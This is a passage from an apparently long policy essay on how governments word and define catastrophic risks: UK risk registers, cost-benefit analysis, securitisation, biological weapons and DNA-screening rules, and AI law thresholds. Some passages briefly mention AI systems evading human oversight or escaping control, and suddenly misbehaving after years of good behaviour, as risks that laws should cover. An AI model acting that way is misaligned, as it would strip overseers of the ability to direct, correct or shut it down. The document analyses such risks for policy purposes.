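The vocabulary probably deserves little credit for these changes. The government had adopted the phrase about catastrophic-impact events before *Future Proof* came out, and Covid-19 had given ministers a reason to care about rare disasters. Public inquiries into Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire also made recommendations on how the government assesses risk. The researchers can perhaps claim to have had specific proposals ready, in suitable language, when ministers were looking for some.

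The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) has an entry on AI that covers biased outputs, lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and the possible use of AI to design bioweapons, but not loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, avoided a direct answer. He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department had its own AI risk register, which did include such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the July 2026 National Risk Register still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

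One department names the danger explicitly, while the officials who compile the list of national emergencies leave AI mostly to a different process. They count AI as something that makes other emergencies worse, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the new scenarios for attacks on data centres and water systems allow for up to 200 deaths. The government has also written five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off". The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that the government hopes departments will use them as a shared baseline.

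### What the "reasonable worst case" leaves out

For each danger on the National Risk Register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government defines as the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely variations are discounted. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses the same method. Discounting those variations makes sense because preparing for every conceivable flood would leave a council no money to prepare for other dangers, such as fires.

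But this method discounts the variations that most worry people concerned about global catastrophes. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* includes the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory. Officials gave it an impact score of 2 out of 5, or "limited", and put its likelihood in the lowest band, below 0.2 per cent. In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues had warned that laboratory accidents could have worse consequences than Covid-19. Both judgements may be right, because most leaks would infect few people and a very rare one might start a pandemic. An official could therefore plan only for small leaks and still say truthfully that laboratory accidents are on the register.

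Ord and colleagues point out that the government once published an estimate of "up to 100 fatalities" for a new infectious disease other than flu. Officials planned mainly for influenza, and their strategy for it had no plan for a lockdown. They have since widened their approach. Their current scenario for an unknown "disease X" assumes that up to half the population falls ill, which is serious but would still leave a functioning government to respond.

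Another problem is that the scoring gives any death toll above 1,000 the top fatality score of 5, which officials label "catastrophic". Academics who use the 10 per cent definition of a global catastrophe mean more than 800 million deaths, a threshold about 800,000 times higher. The top band also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same fatality score as one that killed everybody.

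Officials also score mainly the domestic effects, even when the event happens abroad. In the 2025 register, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies is in the same square of the risk matrix as low temperatures and snow. This makes some sense for a British emergency planner, who has to deal with whatever reaches Britain, but it would be a very poor way to rank dangers to humanity.

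Short assessment periods make slow or uncertain dangers look small. Ord has estimated a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. If that chance were the same every year, it would come to about 0.5 per cent over five years and 0.2 per cent over two. The 2025 register puts anything under 0.2 per cent in its lowest likelihood band, so this danger could land there if officials treated it as malicious and therefore assessed it over two years. A low score doesn't necessarily keep a danger off the register, since officials include some very unlikely events, such as a civil nuclear accident, but it does make the danger easy to put off.

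Reclassifying AI as a chronic risk avoids the time limit but implies that the harm will be gradual. The government defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, way of life or national security. This describes lost jobs and spreading disinformation well enough, but it poorly describes a system that behaves well for years and then suddenly stops.

The term "resilience" only partly fits extinction risk. The government promised a strategy to "prevent, prepare for, respond to and recover from risks". Recovery makes resilience attractive to planners, because a stockpile or a trained response team is useful in many emergencies, whatever their cause. But Ord and colleagues define existential risks as ones that allow no meaningful recovery. Nobody is left to recover after extinction, so nearly all the useful work is prevention. *Future Proof* proposes some preventive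 measures, such as screening all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. However, a ministry could call itself resilient after buying generators and training volunteers, without adopting either measure.

### The argument from cost-benefit analysis

Finance ministries compare costs with benefits, and agencies that regulate roads or pollution already put a value on lives saved. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that this method would justify far more spending on catastrophic risk, even if governments gave no weight to future generations. They wrote partly for longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. Many voters do not share the longtermist view, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. No democratic government could keep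 demanding such sacrifices.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85 per cent per decade. An average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

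They then imagine that the US government spends $400 billion over a decade on measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that this lowers the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points. To value the benefit, they use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's range for this value starts at about $7 million.

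| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an American dies if a catastrophe happens | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion people | At least 5/9 |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 percentage points | About 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

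The benefit of $646 billion exceeds the cost of $400 billion, even with a low value for each life and a high discount rate of 7 per cent a year. About 79 per cent of the benefit, or $510 billion, goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at the department's main figure of $11.8 million, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

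The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit present evidence, and to accept that the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious figures, the programme stops paying for itself if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. An official who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that will reject the programme. Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle this disagreement about probability, but it gives the two sides a useful common way to state it.

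A total for the whole package can also hide individual measures that are poor value. An agency would normally want to know what each measure achieves, but the effect of a vaccine programme is much easier to estimate than that of a research grant on AI alignment. The measures with the weakest evidence could go unfunded, even if they addressed the largest risk.

Technical wording also matters in discounting. The British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, the Green Book, uses a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, £1 million of benefit thirty years from now counts as about £356,000 today. Ord and colleagues asked the Treasury to lower the rate. The change would favour long-term projects of every kind, so the Treasury could make it without taking a view on human extinction, but it would have to accept higher costs now.

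Describing catastrophic risk through standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out the special loss that Parfit saw in extinction, because the analysis values the last 1 per cent of deaths the same as any other 1 per cent. Refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild civilisation therefore look like a poor investment, since they would save hardly anyone alive today.

Shulman and Thornley accept this, but think the practical loss is small. The most promising ways to reduce existential risk also save lives in the near term, so a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. Further spending reduces the risk by less and less. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, making the total risk 1 per cent. Safer research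 that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. An early warning network that then halves the second cuts it by only another quarter of a point. The government could also pay for refuges if enough of today's citizens wanted them.

This argument gives advocates a persuasive reason to use cost-benefit analysis, but it also counts against the idea that officials mainly lack the right vocabulary. American regulators have used cost-benefit analysis for decades, yet by Shulman and Thornley's account the United States spent only about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. They attribute this mostly to incentives, since everyone shares the benefits of a safer world while the people who work for it bear the burden.

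### Security and exceptional measures

Security is the only one of the borrowed vocabularies that already uses the word "existential". Securitisation means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. Scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed the theory in the 1990s. It holds that somebody first declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, leaders can act outside normal politics, for example with secret programmes or emergency powers. In 2020, the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed applying the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, and called the result "existential security".

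Describing catastrophic risk as a national security problem is attractive because defence and intelligence agencies have money and the attention of leaders, and planning for enemies' worst intentions is part of their job. They can also discuss dangers that would sound like science fiction in a health ministry. For example, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has warned of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

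Hobson and Corry think Sears did the field a service by stating openly what others had assumed about security, but they criticise the proposal. They doubt that "humanity" is a neutral thing to protect. Governments have used the word before to exclude people whom they called savages, and treating everyone as one endangered population hides that some countries cause more of the risk and others suffer more from it. In practice, the most powerful states would probably decide what humanity's interests are.

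They also object to treating a risk as a threat. A threat is direct and close, such as an army on the border, while a risk is a possibility of future harm, and almost anything can contribute to one. A government that claims exceptional powers against possibilities may never find a reason to give those powers up. Their example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. They think it leads towards worldwide surveillance and preventive policing.

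Finally, they question whether people can separate security from the nation state just by saying that something larger needs protecting. Modern security institutions developed around the Second World War and the Cold War, when they had an enemy to counter. An official trained in these institutions may hear "protect humanity from AI" and conclude that her country must build it before its rivals do.

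This criticism is largely conceptual. Hobson and Corry do not show that security language has already produced such abuses in the field of existential risk, and some catastrophes, such as a fast-spreading engineered virus, might well need exceptional measures. But their point about enemies applies in practice to the British register, where officials score a malicious risk by weighing the intent and capability of hostile actors and the vulnerability of their targets. They would find it hard to score intent for an AI system that escapes control by accident, because there is no hostile human behind it. Security officials who take up AI, as those at the renamed AI institutes have, may find it easier to work on terrorists who misuse a model than on a model that nobody meant to be dangerous.

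### What Carol Cohn could no longer say

A borrowed vocabulary can also change the person who borrows it. The scholar Carol Cohn described this in 1987 in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*. In 1984 she attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons, then spent a year at a university centre for defence studies among people who developed theories of nuclear war. She wanted to understand how they could talk so calmly about it and hoped to argue with them.

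When she spoke in ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. So she learned their terms, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians and "countervalue" for attacks on cities. They began to take her seriously. She enjoyed being fluent, and she became less afraid of nuclear war. The language put her in the position of someone planning how to use the weapons, who has less occasion to think about being attacked with them.

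Carol Cohn found that the better she spoke the language of nuclear defense experts, the less she could express the concerns that had led her to study them. Their nearest term for peace was "strategic stability", which meant a balance of weapons that gave neither side a reason to strike first. She quoted an argument that under one such balance, an attacker would have to use two missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, and would end up worse off than the country it attacked. The argument is correct if one counts only missiles, but it leaves out the people living in the attacked country, which would have taken perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions.

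Cohn's account is one observer's report on a small community, and it does not compare the decisions of people who spoke the language with those of people who refused to. But the pattern is recognisable in the other vocabularies. An advocate can ask a risk assessor whether a laboratory leak deserves a 2 or a 3, or an economist whether the right discount rate is 3 per cent or 7. Asking either of them whether anyone should build a technology that might kill everybody is much harder, and after a few years of productive meetings the advocate may stop trying. Advocates can partly guard against this by recording their original concern outside the meetings, as Ord did when he gave the Lords his one-in-six estimate.

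Cohn had learned the strategists' language because she assumed that fluency would give her a say in decisions. She also came to doubt that assumption, concluding that strategists' technical reasoning more often served to justify decisions that politicians, the armed forces and weapons makers had made for other reasons.

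## Deciding what a rule covers: lists and general clauses

Officials usually need a rule that covers a danger before they can act on it, even when they recognise it as their responsibility. Drafters can define what a rule covers in two main ways. A list-based rule covers only the items it names, such as anthrax bacteria, the smallpox virus and ricin. A general clause covers anything with a stated purpose, property or effect, even if the drafters had never heard of it.

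Lists are much easier to apply than general clauses. A laboratory manager can check the freezer against a list in an afternoon, and an inspector can repeat the check without any argument about whether anthrax is covered. But someone has to add each new item, often only after it exists. A general clause doesn't need such updates, but people will disagree about what it means. A 2026 US policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens is one example. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government would fund, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. AI laws often use a numerical threshold instead, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, which is fairly easy to check but can also go out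 of date.

### The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons without naming any germ. Its main obligation is in Article I.

| Words in Article I | What they cover |
|---|---|
| "never in any circumstances" | War and peace alike, with no exception for retaliation |
| "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" | Every step from development to storage, so a state can break the promise long before it has a usable weapon |
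| "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins" | Bacteria, viruses and other biological agents, along with the poisons that organisms make |
| "whatever their origin or method of production" | Material from nature, a laboratory culture or a DNA synthesiser |
| "of types and in quantities" | Both the choice of agent and the amount, so a gram may be legal where a tonne is not |
| "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" | Anything that a state cannot justify as, for example, vaccine research |
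| "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" | Bombs, sprayers and other equipment, which have their own paragraph |

The article does not mention using such weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited in war.

Someone who builds a virus from synthetic DNA, instead of taking it from an infected animal, has changed only the method of production. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on this point to argue that the treaty covers synthetic agents. Because of a comma after "agents", the treaty's phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" could apply only to toxins, and *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, connects it with toxins. But this hardly matters, because "microbial or other biological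 agents" is not restricted to natural ones.

A lawyer might also ask whether a strand of DNA in a test tube is an "agent" at all. The treaty's members have dealt with this without having to amend the treaty, at review conferences where they must take new science into account. In 2011 they declared that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments. A 2022 summary of their agreements includes agents "naturally or artificially created or altered, as well as their components".

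The drawback of this breadth is that the test depends on purpose, which an inspector cannot determine from the contents of a freezer. A flask of anthrax bacteria is legal if it is meant for testing a vaccine but illegal if it is meant for filling a bomb. But James Revill, an arms control researcher, told SIGNAL Media that an "intent-based definition" lets the treaty cover things that would be very hard to predict. The ICRC overview reports no disputes among the parties about the definition. They argue about facts instead. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, the United States said the work was for public health, and the members could not agree on a finding.

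The convention binds states, so each government needs domestic law to control what companies and individuals do. Article IV requires "any necessary measures", and many governments have met this general duty with lists. Alexanian and colleagues found that every country they knew to have DNA synthesis companies included genetic material in its export controls. But the lists that apply within a country often name only whole pathogens, as in Australia, Japan and South Korea. A company in Sydney might need a licence to ship a gene from a listed virus to Singapore, while the list covering sales within Australia might not mention that gene.

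Alexanian and colleagues argue that the treaty obliges states to close this gap, and that they should do so by screening DNA orders. Two of the four work for an organisation that promotes screening. They make a strong case that the treaty covers synthetic DNA, but a weaker one that states have a duty to control it at home, because the phrase "any necessary measures" leaves each government considerable room to decide what is necessary.

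### Select agents and DNA screening in the United States

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins named by the health and agriculture departments. Laboratories that work with them must register, have staff pass security checks and admit inspectors, and people who break the rules can go to prison. According to Legis1 (2026), summarising a report to Congress, the United States has no single federal law enforcing biosafety and biosecurity beyond this programme.

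The list tends to follow events. Officials added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in October 2005, the same month that scientists announced they had rebuilt it. The list also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reads this narrowly, as material that can generate infectious virus inside a host without outside help. The list does not cover fragments that cannot do this, or the complete genome of a new, unlisted virus.

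Screening aims to catch the danger earlier, when someone orders the genetic material. Companies make DNA from a sequence in a customer's digital file. Before filling the order, they can compare the sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The government first recommended this in 2010. In 2023 the health department widened its advice to include all sequences that contribute to disease or poisoning, "whether from regulated or unregulated agents", according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. This was a general clause based on what a sequence does, but companies were free to ignore it.

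A 2024 framework then made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 and in May told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether the science office had done so. The deadline was about as explicit as policy wording can be, but the office faced no consequences for missing it.

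The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA and RNA) through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole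 institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. This seems a sensible compromise, since technical staff can update a list faster than Congress can amend a statute. But NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang (2026) reported in a Chinese science newspaper, in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, that Drew Endy of Stanford University said the agency had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money.

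The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded buyers, whether they are laboratories, companies or individuals, although officials are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages" screening of all orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for wider rules, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Other critics Wang cites object to the biological scope. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought some key wording was still vague, and worried that buyers could avoid the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out older benchtop machines and that people can modify pathogens without synthesising them.

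Congress could require every supplier to screen. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Large synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market, partly because they now compete with firms that skip the safeguards. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says foreign suppliers might also adopt American standards to keep their access to American buyers. With these companies and members of both parties in favour, congressional gridlock looks like a bigger obstacle than finding suitable wording.

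### From named diseases to any health emergency

Under the 1969 International Health Regulations, states had to report six diseases to the World Health Organization. By 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained on the list. The illness later called SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002. It was not on the list, and China took about three months to report it.

The International Health Regulations, which states rewrote in 2005, now define disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people. This includes the results of a laboratory accident or an attack. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, or there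 is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. The drafters also kept a short list of diseases that governments must always report, including smallpox and SARS, so that nobody can dispute whether to report them.

It is hard to tell how much difference the new wording made. WHO learned of Covid-19 on 31 December 2019, within weeks of the first known cases and much faster than with SARS. But its staff found the news in a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and then had to ask China for details. The new wording gave WHO a clear legal basis for asking. The internet and the memory of SARS may explain the faster detection as well as the wording does.

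The 2005 International Health Regulations had only one level of alarm, a "public health emergency of international concern". The WHO's director-general declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments took drastic measures only in March, around the time he called it a pandemic, a word with no legal force in the regulations. They may have been responding less to the word than to the overflowing hospitals in northern Italy.

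In 2024 states agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The change took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected it. To qualify, a disease must be communicable and require a coordinated international response across whole governments and societies. It must also be spreading widely among countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. Because a high risk is enough, the director-general can act before the worst has happened, but governments can dispute nearly every part of the test.

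### "Major disaster" and "emergency" in American law

The Stafford Act, under which the US president sends federal help after disasters, has one definition that depends partly on an event's cause and another that does not. Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) explains how the two came to differ. In 1974 Congress defined both "emergency" and "major disaster" with a list of events, from hurricanes to explosions, that ended with "other catastrophe". President Carter used the emergency definition for toxic waste at Love Canal in 1978 and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980. The 1980 decision was especially controversial, and an official from Congress's auditing office told senators that the law was unclear about such cases.

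Congress separated the terms in 1988. An emergency is now "any occasion or instance" in which the president decides that federal help is needed to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". A major disaster opens up long-term aid, such as money to rebuild public buildings. Emergency aid is mostly short-term and has an initial limit of $5 million, which the president can exceed.

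If an AI system shut down a region's power grid, the president could declare an emergency. A major disaster declaration would be harder to justify unless there was also a fire, flood or explosion. In 2020 every state received a major disaster declaration for Covid-19, which counted as a natural catastrophe. Lawyers would find that reading much harder to defend for a virus that somebody had plainly engineered.

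Even so, the president's decision has often mattered more than the definitions, and some events have gone without a declaration that the wording could have supported. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush refused the state's request for an emergency declaration. Congress had widened the emergency definition four months earlier so that it was not limited to natural disasters, though a local mayor told Congress that declarations were only for those. President Clinton likewise refused a major disaster declaration for the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, although the definition covers any explosion that does enough damage. Extreme heat is natural and can kill more than a thousand people in one summer, yet the Congressional Research Service notes that it has not historically received declarations.

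The federal government can still help after refusing a request. During the 1980 heat wave, Carter turned down Missouri's request but told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate help, and other agencies paid for fans, air conditioners and utility bills.

### Britain's influenza strategy

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza.

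The strategy named influenza, but it also contained something like a general clause. Its drafters wrote that officials could adapt the plans to another infectious disease, such as SARS. Officials did too little to adapt them, so the word "influenza" does not fully explain the lack of preparation. In 2016 they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, but did not properly follow up the questions this raised about quarantine and contact tracing. Later, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from pandemic planning.

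The deeper problem was that the strategy's drafters assumed governments could not stop a new influenza virus from spreading. They therefore concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths, and gave little thought to suppressing an outbreak or to the costs of trying. The assumption would have done as much damage in a document called "Pandemic Strategy".

The wording probably did some harm. A plan for one disease gives officials a reason to stockpile for that disease, and Britain's large supply of influenza antivirals was no use against a coronavirus. The government's low estimate of deaths from other new infections also made planning for influenza look sufficient. South Korea changed its laws on testing and contact tracing after a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, and it used those powers in 2020. Its recent experience of a coronavirus seems to explain this better than superior drafting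 does. The title of the British strategy seems to have been a minor cause compared with its assumptions and the failure to update it.

### Which rules would cover mirror bacteria?

Many biological molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it because they identify many invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

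Thirty-eight scientists warned of these dangers in December 2024. A German government advisory committee later supported their main findings, and leading scientists in several countries now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The main potential benefit given in WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* is that the bacteria could serve as factories for mirror molecules used in medicines and research.

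| Text | Would it cover mirror bacteria? | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, if they have no peaceful justification | Development |
| US select-agent list | Only if officials add them | Possession, once listed |
| US DNA screening policy | Partly, at best | An order for genetic material |
| International Health Regulations | Yes | An escape or the first suspicious illnesses |
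| Stafford Act "emergency" | Yes, if the president so decides | The threat of a catastrophe |
| Stafford Act "major disaster" | Doubtful, since people would have made them | After serious damage |
| UK influenza strategy of 2011 | Only if officials adapted it | After an outbreak began |

The Biological Weapons Convention applies at the earliest stage, but it works best against a government that wants a weapon. A scientist who hoped to make medicines could offer a peaceful justification. The treaty's members could respond by recording, at a review conference, their view that the one plausible benefit is too small to justify an organism this dangerous. That would be a new use of the purpose test, and some members would probably resist it because the treaty also commits them not to hamper peaceful biology.

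DNA screening could also miss the danger, because screeners look mainly at the order of the letters in a sequence, and a mirror version of a harmless gut bacterium would have the same sequence as the original. A supplier would know that a customer wanted mirror DNA, because making it takes special ingredients, but a rule would have to require the supplier to report the order. The select-agent list would cover the organism only if officials named it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group export* asks forecasters whether mirror products will be on any of several control lists, including the American, British and Canadian ones, by the end of 2032.

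The health regulations are broad enough to cover an escape, though declaring a pandemic emergency might prompt an argument over whether the disease is "communicable" if people caught the bacteria from soil and dust instead of from one another. The regulations would help little by then, since most of the useful work would have to happen before anyone made the organism, when peaceful research faces the fewest controls.

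Legislators could write a clear general clause for this case, such as a ban on creating any self-replicating organism built from mirror-image molecules. A chemist could say whether an organism met that description. Deciding which earlier steps to ban would be harder, because individual mirror molecules have legitimate uses and WHO does not regard them as a focus of concern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants scientists and security experts to identify the advances that would bring mirror life uncomfortably close and to set limits around them, which would amount to drawing up a list before the danger existed.

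### Broad coverage without enforcement

Attention to a rule's scope may be misplaced if nobody checks whether people obey it. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and joined it. It then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, disguised as civilian research, though no loophole in Article I made this legal. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

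The convention still has no inspectorate. Negotiations to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. According to researchers quoted by SIGNAL Media, it argued that inspections would expose the commercial secrets of biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies without solving the problem, because biological activity is impossible to verify. The point about verification has some merit, since the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and inspectors can learn very little from an empty, freshly cleaned tank.

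The treaty's ban gave other governments agreed grounds for calling the Soviet programme illegal once they had evidence of it, but it did not produce that evidence. American inspectors can enter laboratories that hold select agents, so the narrow list probably does more to control the organisms it names than the treaty does.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general clause with lists. It bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and its schedules list particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can check. The nerve agents known as Novichoks were not on the schedules in 2018, when Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the general ban still made the attack illegal. Members added several families of Novichoks to the schedules, effective June 2020. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar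 nerve agent that the schedules still did not include, and the convention's inspectors never investigated in Russia.

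## Defining a catastrophe in numbers: thresholds in AI law

Laws on advanced AI use numbers to define how much harm a danger must threaten to count as a catastrophe, and which AI models are powerful enough for their developers to have special duties. California sets the first threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the second at more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) of computing to train the model. The computing figure is already becoming a less accurate measure of the danger it was meant to capture, although both numbers look more precise than a phrase such as "serious harm".

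### The definitions compared

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act began as a rather different bill, but amendments brought it close to California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the amended definitions and notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. As of December 2026, the act has been passed but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

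The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". Its duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
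|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or damage required | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The same | No number; a "significant impact" on the EU market through the model's reach or its harmful effects |
| Harms named | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control | The same | In the act, harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society; in the code, the same four types of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
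| Loss of control | A catastrophic risk if it could cause the losses above; reportable if it causes death or injury | The same | One of four risks that signatories of the code must assess, with no minimum harm |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption that the developer can contest |
| Who can change the threshold | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |

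In both states, the heaviest duties fall only on developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm meets a numerical threshold and arises in one of a few listed ways. Suppose a popular AI model gave millions of investors the same bad advice and caused a financial crash. Losses might reach trillions of dollars, but this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. The EU's definition could cover it, because it includes harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale.

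Both American laws name loss of control, which the British analysis of chronic risks leaves out. The EU's code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It goes further by requiring signatories to assess that possibility without first showing that more than 50 people might die.

The American threshold of more than 50 deaths is also far below the academic thresholds for a global catastrophe. The low number is not a problem in itself, since any event that kills a tenth of humanity also exceeds it. But a company could write a respectable plan for stopping a terrorist with a nerve agent, and the definition would not require it to give more attention to an engineered pandemic.

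No fact about AI seems to favour 50 casualties over some other round number. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, and New York's original bill also used 100. The final figure of 50 has since spread by copying. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports, from a confidential copy that Politico obtained, that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Companies that operate in many jurisdictions would rather follow one arbitrary number than several, so the first legislature to choose one may settle it for the rest.

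### Why drafters use proxies

Legislators care about what a model can do, such as help a novice make a pathogen. Nobody can measure that before the model exists, and experts disagree about how to measure it afterwards. Drafters therefore use a proxy that is easy to measure. For AI, the proxy is usually the amount of computing used in training, because more computing has generally produced more capable models.

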